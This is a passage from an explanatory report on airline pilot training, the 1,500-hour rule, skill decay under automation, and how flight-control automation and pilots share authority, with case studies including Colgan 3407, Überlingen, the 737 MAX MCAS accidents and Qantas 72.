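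Both systems then require a type rating, a qualification for one model of aircraft or a family of similar ones. Over several weeks, the pilot studies the aircraft's systems, practises normal and emergency procedures in a full-motion simulator and takes a test. New pilots in Europe usually also practise landings in the real aircraft without passengers. Most American first officers did not need a type rating until 2013.

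After the type rating, the new first officer starts carrying passengers, with a training captain in the other seat who can take over at any moment. Promotion to captain follows the same pattern years later. In Europe, the candidate trains in the simulator as captain, passes a check, makes at least ten flights under supervision and then passes another check on the line. The candidate may have flown the same aircraft for years, so most of what is new is the decision-making.

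| Legal minimums | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial licence | Age 18; 250 hours, or 190 on an approved course | Age 18; 200 hours, or 150 on an integrated course |
| First officer on an airliner | Age 21 and 750 to 1,500 hours, depending on background | Age 18; about 200 hours, or a multi-crew licence with 240 hours of training, mostly in simulators |
| Supervised airline flying for a new jet first officer | Normally 25 hours, with 100 hours on the type within 120 days | Typically 100 hours or 40 flights |
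| Captain | Age 23; full ATP certificate and 1,000 hours in airline operations | Age 21; 1,500 hours, including 500 in multi-pilot operations, and a command course |
| Simulator checks | Captains every 12 months, with a second check or training session in between; first officers every 24 months, with a check or training every 12 | Airline's check every 6 months; licence check every 12 |
| Check on a normal flight | Captains every 12 months | Both pilots every 12 months |
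| Recent practice | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days |

Airlines often require more than these minimums, especially before promoting anyone to captain. Many also follow alternative training programmes with different intervals, which their regulator has to approve. The 90-day rule matters most on long-haul fleets. A flight from Singapore to London has three or four pilots but only one landing, so some of them have to complete their required landings in a simulator.

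### What a simulator check examines

On a traditional check, the crew works through a list of set manoeuvres, such as an engine failure just after V1, an approach on one engine and a go-around. The list changes little from one check to the next, so pilots can rehearse it. Passing shows that they can carry out a manoeuvre when they expect it, but it is weaker evidence that they would recognise the need for it on a routine flight.

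Competency-based training starts from the abilities that good pilots use in any situation. EASA lists nine: applying procedures, communicating, managing the flight path with automation, managing it by hand, leadership and teamwork, solving problems and making decisions, awareness of the situation, managing workload, and applying knowledge. Evidence-based training uses the same list, but its scenarios are based on accident reports and flight data, so crews spend more time on what goes wrong in current aircraft. ICAO published guidance on evidence-based training in 2013, and European airlines can now use it in place of the traditional checks.

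Suppose a captain and first officer begin a session of this kind by flying a normal route. During the climb, the instructor introduces a slow hydraulic leak. The weather at the destination is getting worse, and the nearest alternative airport has a short runway. The instructor says nothing and takes notes. The first officer, who is flying, handles the aircraft accurately and follows the checklist exactly, but starts it while the captain is still talking to the controller. For half a minute nobody watches the altitude, and the aircraft climbs past the level where it should have stopped.

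Each competency has a set of observable behaviours. The instructor marks each competency from 1 to 5, based on how many of these behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and whether safety suffered. The first officer might get a 4 for procedures and for manual flying but a 2 for workload management. A pilot who got a 1 in any competency would not be allowed to carry passengers again until they had retrained and passed.

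In the second part, the crew practises difficult manoeuvres, including the engine failure, and can repeat them without being marked again. In the third part, the instructor chooses new scenarios that overload the crew, because handling overload was the weakness. This first officer would probably have passed a traditional check, with a comment about the altitude.

Evidence-based training depends heavily on the instructor. Two instructors can watch the same crew and disagree about whether a decision deserves a 2 or a 3, so airlines have to train instructors to grade consistently and then compare their grades. No one has shown that airlines using this training have fewer accidents, and that would be as hard to prove as it is for crew resource management. The case for it rests on the more modest claim that practice works best when it resembles the problems pilots will face.

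Any such system also fails if the people running it don't follow the rules. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let pilots with extra training fly some two-pilot Cessna business jets alone. According to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*, the agency cited widespread noncompliance among the training providers, as well as a higher accident rate, which industry groups dispute.

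### Colgan Air 3407 and training for surprise

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Dash 8-Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, in icing conditions. According to the FAA, the captain added too little power after levelling off, and neither pilot noticed the airspeed falling. The stick shaker then vibrated the control column to warn of a stall.

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain instead pulled back on the control column, and when a device called the stick pusher moved the column forward to lower the nose, he pulled against that too. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which reduced lift further. The aircraft hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

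The NTSB named the captain's response to the stall warning as the probable cause of the Colgan crash. He had failed several flight tests during his career and had not told Colgan about all of them. But the board also found that the industry's training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall. Pilots practised recovering at the first warning, which they knew was coming, and instructors stressed losing as little height as possible, which can teach a pilot to hold the nose up. Colgan did not require its pilots to practise with the stick pusher in the simulator.

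By the principle at the start of this section, the captain is only partly to blame. He is to blame for not watching the airspeed, a basic skill he had shown many times, and both pilots are to blame for breaking the rule against unrelated conversation at low altitude, which they could easily have followed. He is not to blame to the same degree for the recovery, because his airline had never had him perform one under anything like those conditions.

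Regulators have since changed the training. Since 2019 American airline pilots have had to practise full stalls, recovery from extreme attitudes and flight with unreliable airspeed in the simulator. Since the end of that year, Europe has required upset recovery training, with at least five hours of theory and three hours in a real aircraft, before a pilot's first type rating on a multi-pilot aircraft. A simulator can't reproduce sustained g-forces or much of the fear, and the small aerobatic aircraft that schools use don't handle like jets, so each kind of training provides some of what the other lacks.

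Surprise is harder to train for, because pilots expect something surprising in a training session. In a 2013 study, Stephen Casner of NASA and two colleagues tested airline pilots on familiar emergencies, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded promptly when the emergencies were presented as they are in training, but their responses were slower and varied more when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

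In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave two small groups of pilots practice with the same kinds of control problem. One group could predict what was coming, while the other faced varied problems in an unpredictable order and later did better on a new, unexpected problem. The researchers also tested a memory aid for startled pilots, with steps for calming down and taking stock before acting. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions, but some went through the steps before dealing with the immediate danger. So airlines can train for surprise to some extent, mostly by making sessions less predictable, though these experiments involved few pilots and tested them soon after the training.

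### The 1,500-hour rule

After the Colgan accident, Congress required more experience as well as better training. Supporters of the experience requirement argue that pilots learn judgement by dealing with real weather and real mistakes when nobody else can take over the aircraft. A training course can't provide all of this experience. New first officers who haven't learned judgement in smaller aircraft will learn it with passengers on board, and their captains will have less help in the meantime.

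Supporters also point to the safety record. Perkinson writes that US airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the law, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. In a 2025 statement carried by Capitol Releases, Representative Nick Langworthy said there had not been "a single commercial airline crash due to pilot error" since the law was passed.

The figures are weak evidence that requiring more experience of first officers saved lives. Two of the worst accidents of the earlier period, the explosion of TWA flight 800 in 1996 and the rudder failure on USAir flight 427 in 1994, killed 362 people for reasons unrelated to first officers' experience. The 2010 law also brought in stricter limits on duty hours, better records of pilots' past failures, training for upsets and formal safety management, any of which might have saved lives.

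Langworthy's claim is true only if "commercial airline" excludes cargo carriers. In February 2019 the first officer of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 freighter became disoriented and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft dived into a bay in Texas, killing all three people on board. He was subject to the 1,500-hour rule and had about 5,000 hours. He had also failed training at several airlines and concealed some of those failures from Atlas.

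The Colgan pilots are also an awkward example for the rule. When they crashed, the captain had about 3,400 hours and the first officer about 2,200. The rule would have delayed the captain's hiring, because he joined Colgan with only about 600 hours, but the first officer joined with just under 1,500.

The FAA estimated that requiring every first officer to hold an ATP certificate would cost $6.4 billion, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for that requirement alone. Letting military pilots and graduates qualify with fewer hours would save $2.3 billion. The new course and the type rating would cost $313 million and bring $577 million in safety benefits. The agency found that the new standards together could have prevented 58 accidents at airlines and smaller commercial operators over ten years, which killed 99 people.

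That does not prove that flight hours are useless. Investigators can report that nobody taught a pilot to recover from a stall, but they can hardly report that another 500 hours would have made the pilot notice the airspeed. The FAA also had no need to make a case for the hours requirement, because it would have taken effect even without a regulation.

The main research against judging pilots by their flight hours is the Pilot Source Study, a series of studies by researchers at American aviation universities. The first, in 2010, examined the training records of 2,156 new pilots at regional airlines. Those who needed the least extra training tended to have aviation degrees from accredited programmes, experience as flight instructors and between 500 and 1,000 flight hours when hired. Pilots hired with more hours than that did not tend to do better.

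A pilot who struggles in an airline's classroom, however, won't necessarily go on to crash. The airlines also chose these pilots, and probably took low-hour applicants only if they looked unusually good. Other airlines may already have turned down a pilot who reaches a regional airline with 3,000 hours. And the universities have an interest in showing that a degree can replace flying time. Still, their result fits how most people learn. An instructor learns much less from the thousandth hour of circling a small airfield with a student than from the first, and can't learn to fly a jet in a crew from any of those hours.

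European airlines have put pilots with a few hundred flying hours into jets for decades, without an obvious increase in accidents. But they choose and train those pilots for airline flying, often from their first lesson. This rough comparison suggests that structured training can replace much of the experience, provided that someone pays for it and checks it. Because the European record depends on that training, it doesn't support cutting the American minimum for flying hours and changing nothing else.

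The 1,500-hour rule was still in force in 2026, despite several attempts to loosen it. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy qualify with 750 hours, and the agency refused. Senator John Thune then proposed changing the requirement through the bill to renew the FAA's powers. Flying's *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1,500-hour Pilot Rule* describes his proposal as putting the quality of training ahead of its quantity. Congress passed the bill in 2024 and kept the 1,500-hour requirement.

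Bryan Bedford, Republic's chief executive at the time, now runs the FAA. In 2014 he called the rule "largely inflexible and arbitrary," according to Plane & Pilot's *Bedford Confirmed to Lead FAA Amid Turmoil*. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, he declined to commit to keeping it, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025). Perkinson says Bedford told senators in December that he fully supported the rule in conjunction with structured training.

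The 2024 law also required the FAA to create an "enhanced qualification program", in which airlines would give extra training to pilots seeking the restricted certificate. Congress's audit office reported that, as of February 2026, the FAA had settled the requirements internally but had not issued them or set a date for doing so (GAO, 2026). Some operators have avoided the rule. Perkinson objects to SkyWest Charter, which won approval in 2025 to fly scheduled passengers in 30-seat jets under the regulations for smaller commercial operators, which do not require a first officer to hold an ATP certificate.

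### Skills that fade under automation

The dispute over hours is about pilots who are starting out. But a captain with 15,000 hours may have spent nearly all of them watching an autopilot, and could have lost skills that the licence still certifies.

Some flying skills last better than others. In 1971 Richard Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. They still handled the controls well but had forgotten many of the procedures. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines whether the same pattern appears in airline pilots who fly all the time, but mostly through automation.

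In one study, 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 hours each, spent about five hours in a simulator. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. Sometimes they used the autopilot, and sometimes they steered by hand but followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. At other times they flew by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two said they ever practised that last method in service.

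The pilots still performed fairly well. On the approach, nobody strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, and the few who drifted off the radio beams noticed quickly and went around. Speed control was worst in the missed approach, when pilots steered by hand but left the thrust to the autothrottle. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when they controlled the thrust themselves too.

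Pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight without the flight management computer and its map, and only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the radio beacons and fly to them. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

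The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly turned off the system that would normally announce them.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
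| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Noticing the failure was therefore not the main difficulty. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, the correction the Colgan captain failed to make, but only five added thrust. Pilots who said they had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest.

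During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them if they don't. But the study had only 16 volunteers, and something else, such as general conscientiousness, could explain the link.

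The test was harsher than normal flying. The other pilot worked for the researchers and offered no advice, so the experiment removed the cross-check as well as the automation. The researchers also had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they can't tell whether a weak skill had been lost or was never strong. All the pilots had learned to fly on basic instruments early in their careers, and the researchers warn that the reassuring half of the result may not apply to pilots who have had less of that training.

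A larger study makes the reassuring finding about hand-flying less certain. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who had flown a manual approach in a simulator. Pilots from long-haul fleets, who make few landings, flew less accurately than those from short-haul fleets, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Together, the two studies suggest that hand-flying skills weaken without becoming dangerously poor, at least in pilots who once learned them thoroughly, but that pilots need more regular practice at working out where the aircraft is and what has failed.

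The FAA has mostly responded with advice. In 2013 it urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, and in 2016 the US transport department's inspector general criticised the FAA for not knowing how often pilots did so. A 2022 FAA circular on flight path management recommends that airlines write a policy on when to fly manually, teach pilots to move between levels of automation, and train monitoring as a separate skill.

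Airlines have reasons to be cautious about hand-flying. In busy airspace it takes up attention, gives the pilot monitoring more to do and makes small deviations more likely, so the safest choice on any one flight may be to leave the autopilot on. But if every crew always does that, pilots get no practice. The kind of practice matters too, because a pilot who steers by hand while following a flight director still relies on a computer for most of the decisions about how to steer.

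Bedford told senators in written answers that airline pilots must maintain their hand-flying skills and not rely too much on automation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025). No American rule sets how much they must fly without the autopilot and flight director between simulator sessions.

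## When pilot and automation disagree: who has the last word

Good hand-flying helps only if the aircraft responds to it. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 touched down on a wet runway at Warsaw and skimmed over the water. The pilots selected reverse thrust, but the computers kept it locked until both main landing gear legs carried enough weight to confirm a landing. By the time the aircraft could brake properly, too little runway remained to stop. The aircraft hit an embankment, and two people died.

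The lock made sense because reverse thrust in flight can destroy an aircraft. But engineers had decided in advance what counted as a landing, and the captain could not override that decision from the cockpit, despite having final legal authority. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the pilots' union ALPA, Rogers (1999) argues that designers who try to remove pilot error this way may only replace it with design error.

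Conventional automation can advise, limit or act. A collision-avoidance computer advises when it announces "climb" and leaves the pilot to move the controls. The A320's lock limited the pilots by blocking part of what they commanded. A stick pusher, like the one the Colgan captain pulled against, acts by moving the controls without a pilot's command.

These labels do not determine who has the last word, because the rules require pilots to follow some kinds of advice, and pilots can switch off some systems that act. On the Embraer EMB-145, according to Rogers, one button on the control column disables the stick pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim together. Some older aircraft had no such switch, so a crew with a faulty pusher had to keep pulling against it.

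### Limits that a pilot cannot exceed

Airbus' *Safety Innovation 7 Flight Envelope Protection* (2023) explains that the company builds its protections into the control laws, the formulas the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. When everything is working, the aircraft is in "normal law", which sets hard limits that the pilot can't exceed, however far they move the stick.

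| Quantity | Typical hard limit in normal law | If the pilot releases the stick |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the structure | 2.5 g to −1 g with flaps up; 2 g to 0 g with flaps out | Returns to about 1 g |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose up, 15 degrees nose down | Holds the flight path |
| Bank | 67 degrees | Rolls back to 33 degrees |
| Speed (A350) | 10 knots below the design dive speed | Slows to below the maximum operating speed |
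| Angle of attack | Slightly below the angle at which the wing stalls | Returns to a lower, safer angle |

The bank limit follows from the load limit. In a level turn, the load in g is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, which gives 2 g at 60 degrees and about 2.5 g at 66. When the FAA approved the A350, it required the bank protection to let pilots reach 66 degrees with the flaps up and 60 with them down. The agency accepts that such protections can restrict manoeuvrability, but sets conditions so that they don't prevent a manoeuvre the crew may need.

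Stall protection depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Suppose an A320 crew on approach gets a warning of high ground ahead, and the pilot flying pulls the stick fully back. At first the stick controls the g-load, and the aircraft pitches up as fast as the load limit allows. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold as the speed drops, the stick controls the angle of attack directly. The engines go to full power automatically. With the stick still fully back, the aircraft climbs at the highest angle of attack the computers permit, and the pilot doesn't have to judge how close the stall is.

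All this depends on the computers having reliable data. The A320 guide by FlyByWire Simulations, a flight-simulator project, says that normal law survives any single failure of a sensor, computer, or electrical or hydraulic system. After certain double failures, the aircraft drops to alternate law, which keeps the load limit but lets a pilot stall the aircraft, as the crew of Air France flight 447 did in 2009. Further failures lead to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick. If all electrical power fails, the pilots still have the rudder pedals and a wheel that trims the tail.

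Another law applies when an aircraft is already far outside its limits, perhaps because of violent turbulence. *Abnormal Attitudes Law*, on the pilots' study site The Wise Pilot, lists triggers that include a bank of more than 125 degrees and a nose more than 50 degrees up or 30 degrees down. The computers then remove every protection except the load limit, so that the protections don't obstruct the recovery.

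### Limits that a pilot can push through

*Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), an engineer's account of Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, distinguishes envelope protection from envelope limiting. Protection deters the pilot from going past a limit, while limiting makes it impossible. The 777 uses only protection. If a pilot rolls it past a set bank angle, a motor pushes back on the control wheel, but the pilot can push harder and bank further. The control column becomes much heavier as the aircraft gets too slow or too fast. A guarded switch on the overhead panel lets the pilots disconnect the computers that provide these protections.

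The choice depended partly on hardware. The 777 has a large wheel and column, mechanically linked between the two seats, so each pilot can feel the resistance and the other pilot's movements. Rogers cites unpublished research suggesting that resistance works poorly on a small sidestick. If so, Airbus may have had little choice but to make its limits hard.

Hard limits let a frightened pilot get nearly all of the aircraft's performance at once. Without them, a pilot escaping from terrain has to pull hard enough to clear it but not so hard that the aircraft stalls or breaks. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757, which had conventional controls and no such limits, hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The crew had pulled up when the terrain warning sounded but left the speed brakes out. Investigators calculated that an aircraft held perfectly at the best angle of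 attack could have passed 300 feet above the point of impact. An Airbus holds that angle and retracts its speed brakes automatically.

ALPA's pilots tested the two designs by flying terrain escapes in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300. When they made a fixed control input and let the aircraft respond, neither aircraft had a distinct advantage. When they aimed for a target, they reached it more quickly and consistently in the Airbus. They also found that no American airline with fly-by-wire Airbuses taught Airbus's procedure of pulling the stick fully back, because none thought it prudent. The pilots still preferred Boeing's soft limits. Rogers calls this preference a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. Because ALPA is a union with an interest in pilot authority, its findings in favour of Airbus are more convincing than its preference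 for Boeing.

The case for soft limits is clearest in a dive. At a steady 390 knots, pulling out of a 30-degree dive takes roughly 1,200 feet of altitude at 2.5 g but about 600 feet at 4 g. Design rules require the structure to survive one and a half times the 2.5 g limit, or about 3.8 g. A pilot about to hit the ground would accept damage to the aircraft, but a hard limit prevents the pilot from using that extra strength. Rogers estimates that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 g, though he reports that no engineering analysis supported a figure that high.

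Something like this happened on 19 February 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew recovered at around 5 g, damaging the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have prolonged the recovery and perhaps made it impossible. But a hard bank limit might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over in the first place. The dive began because the captain left the autopilot to cope with the failed engine and missed the growing roll.

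Each design protects against a different mistake. It is hard to tell from ordinary accident statistics which mistake is more common, because the aircraft also differ in age, routes and pilot training. Rogers proposed combining the designs, with hard limits that a pilot could turn off by pressing a button, but Airbus did not adopt the button.

Some limits have little to do with safety. At the time of Rogers's report, one airline had restricted its A319 engines to 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. Airlines usually imposed such restrictions to save fuel and reduce engine wear. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-90, a pilot could get emergency thrust by pushing the levers past a bar. It is hard to justify denying a pilot that option to save money when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

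### Why a collision warning outranks the controller

In most cockpits, a collision-avoidance system cannot move the controls, but its instructions take legal precedence over a controller's. The usual system, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and calculates which of them might come too close. The crew first hears "traffic, traffic", which means they should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb". When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange data so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

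On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the final minute almost second by second.

Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later the controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend. Just as its crew began the descent, their TCAS called "climb, climb", while the one in the 757 called "descend, descend". The 757's captain, alone at the controls while his co-pilot was in the lavatory, obeyed within about two seconds.

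In the Tupolev, a co-pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and said the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board. The 757's crew had reported their TCAS descent, but the controller did not hear the report.

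The controller was doing the work of several people because a colleague had gone to rest, a practice the company's managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual collision alert on his screen and his direct telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get through.

The Tupolev crew's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had not simply broken the rules. In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, Albright (2012) notes that American rules already put TCAS first. He also describes a similar near-collision over Japan in January 2001, between two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board. A controller mistakenly told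 one crew to descend, and they followed that instruction despite a TCAS command to climb.

Three months after the Überlingen accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. A pilot may now depart from a resolution advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that affect its flight path until the conflict is over.

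TCAS takes priority partly because it has more recent information about the other aircraft than a controller's radar, but mainly because it coordinates its advice to the two crews. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. When one crew follows TCAS and the other follows a controller who doesn't know what TCAS has advised, the aircraft can collide even though both crews made reasonable decisions. A fixed order of priority therefore works better than leaving each crew to choose the more convincing instruction.

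Engineers have since improved the TCAS software's ability to reverse an advisory when one aircraft goes the wrong way. Airbus has also given some aircraft an autopilot that flies the advised manoeuvre itself, though the pilot can still disconnect it.

### One activation of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they are mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings add lift ahead of the wing, so the control column does not get harder to pull back in the way the design rules require. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

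The original version of MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft has two. On Lion Air flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor on the captain's side read about 20 degrees too high. This error alone set off the stall warning on his column as the aircraft lifted off, and it made his airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. MCAS stayed inactive until the crew retracted the flaps, because it worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

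When those conditions were met, the software moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second for up to 2.5 degrees, which takes a little over nine seconds. Pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down electric trim on older 737s, but it didn't stop MCAS. Boeing had bypassed that function for MCAS because a pilot in a real high-angle manoeuvre would already be pulling back.

A pilot could stop the movement with the trim switch under the thumb and bring the nose up again. But five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started another cycle if the sensor still showed too high an angle, and it could repeat this without limit. To end the cycles, the crew had to recognise the problem and flip two cut-out switches beside the throttles. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

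Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted MCAS activity as runaway trim, a fault they had all learned to handle, and would respond within about four seconds. As *Flying* explains, this is why it left MCAS out of pilot training. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor failure, with its stall warning and conflicting instrument readings. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the accident crews had not reacted as Boeing assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on the effect of several simultaneous alerts.

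Runaway trim is usually continuous, but whenever the pilot trimmed, MCAS stopped and then started again. That makes a wrong diagnosis understandable. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The sensor was one of several problems. The Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019) notes that the same fault had occurred on the previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and reached Jakarta, but their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete and nobody fixed the problem. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) says the report lists nine contributing factors, including maintenance, training and Boeing's design.

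After the accident, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suffered a similar sensor failure just after leaving Addis Ababa. Its crew used the switches, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn the trim wheel against the air load. They restored electric trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

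Ethiopian investigators put the blame mainly on MCAS. Their American and French counterparts agreed that it was central but objected that the report neglected the crew's handling of the aircraft, especially the thrust. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because the override worked only if pilots also managed their speed correctly while a false stall warning shook the column. This made it much weaker than the override Boeing had counted on.

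### What changed after the MAX accidents

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot can't overcome it with the column. Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator.

If the two sensors disagree, the software switches MCAS off because it cannot determine which one is wrong. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the MAX safely without MCAS. European regulators still pressed Boeing to add a third reading, calculated from other measurements, and Boeing agreed to develop it.

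According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NTSB also recommended that manufacturers reassess most other passenger aircraft and that the FAA develop sound ways of checking assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical controls without a command from the crew. The Act also tightened supervision of the company employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf and ordered a review of assumptions about pilots' responses. Federal prosecutors separately charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA over what it had disclosed about MCAS.

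These reforms do more to fix the failure to tell people about MCAS than to address the difficulty of predicting how pilots will respond. A regulator can require disclosure and check that it happened. Showing that ordinary crews will diagnose a rare fault within seconds is harder, because it requires tests with realistic alarms and pilots who don't know what is coming, and the results will still vary from crew to crew.

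### When three sensors are not enough

More sensors would have helped on the MAX, but automation with several sensors can still act on false readings. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send bursts of false values. Two minutes later, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack readings by pitching the aircraft down.

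The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt. At least 60 passengers had their seat belts undone. The captain pulled back on the stick at once and reported that nothing seemed to happen at first. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

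Bartley explains the standard defence against bad data with an example from the 777. If three radio altimeters read 200, 200 and 500 feet, the computers use the middle value, 200, so the faulty reading has no effect. The A330 also had three sources for angle of attack, but when one value jumped away from the others, its computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike arrived just as that period ended, the computers could accept it. Engineers had not foreseen spikes with that spacing.

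Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, but investigators never found why the data unit failed. The logic failed far less often than MCAS did, and its commands were brief. But while a command lasted, the Qantas captain could do less to oppose it than the Lion Air captain, who could counter MCAS with a thumb switch.

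Voting among sensors fails when two of them are wrong in the same way, just as a cross-check fails when both pilots rely on the same wrong figure. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The computers accepted the matching readings and, as the speed increased, put the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the pilots had to hold the stick well back to stay level.

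They solved the problem by switching off air data units until the aircraft dropped out of normal law and lost its stall protection. European regulators then ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for doing this. So pilots can override the hard limits, but only indirectly, and only if they know how and have time. Rogers had reported a related danger in 1999, a case in which lightning welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place.

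Soft limits do not prevent this kind of trouble. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up sharply on autopilot because a software error had let its data unit use an accelerometer that had failed years before. The aircraft slowed until the stall warning sounded. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, lowered the nose and returned to Perth, though false data continued to affect the displays and the autothrottle.

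### When the pilots cannot act

The systems described so far are designed for a conscious pilot who can respond, but others take over when nobody does. On the Airbus A350, if the cabin pressure falls dangerously and the crew doesn't react to the warning, the autopilot can start an emergency descent to an altitude where people can breathe. Some Gulfstream business jets also turn away from their route as they descend, to avoid traffic below. Such a system might have saved the Helios passengers, but only if the pilots had recovered at the lower altitude, because the system does not land the aircraft.

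A passenger can start Garmin's Autoland, certified in 2020 for small aircraft, by pressing a button. The system can also start itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses a nearby airport based on runway, weather, terrain and fuel, broadcasts the plan by radio, flies there, lands, and stops the engines. Unlike an airliner's automatic landing, it doesn't need radio beams from the runway. A pilot who recovers can take over by disconnecting the autopilot.

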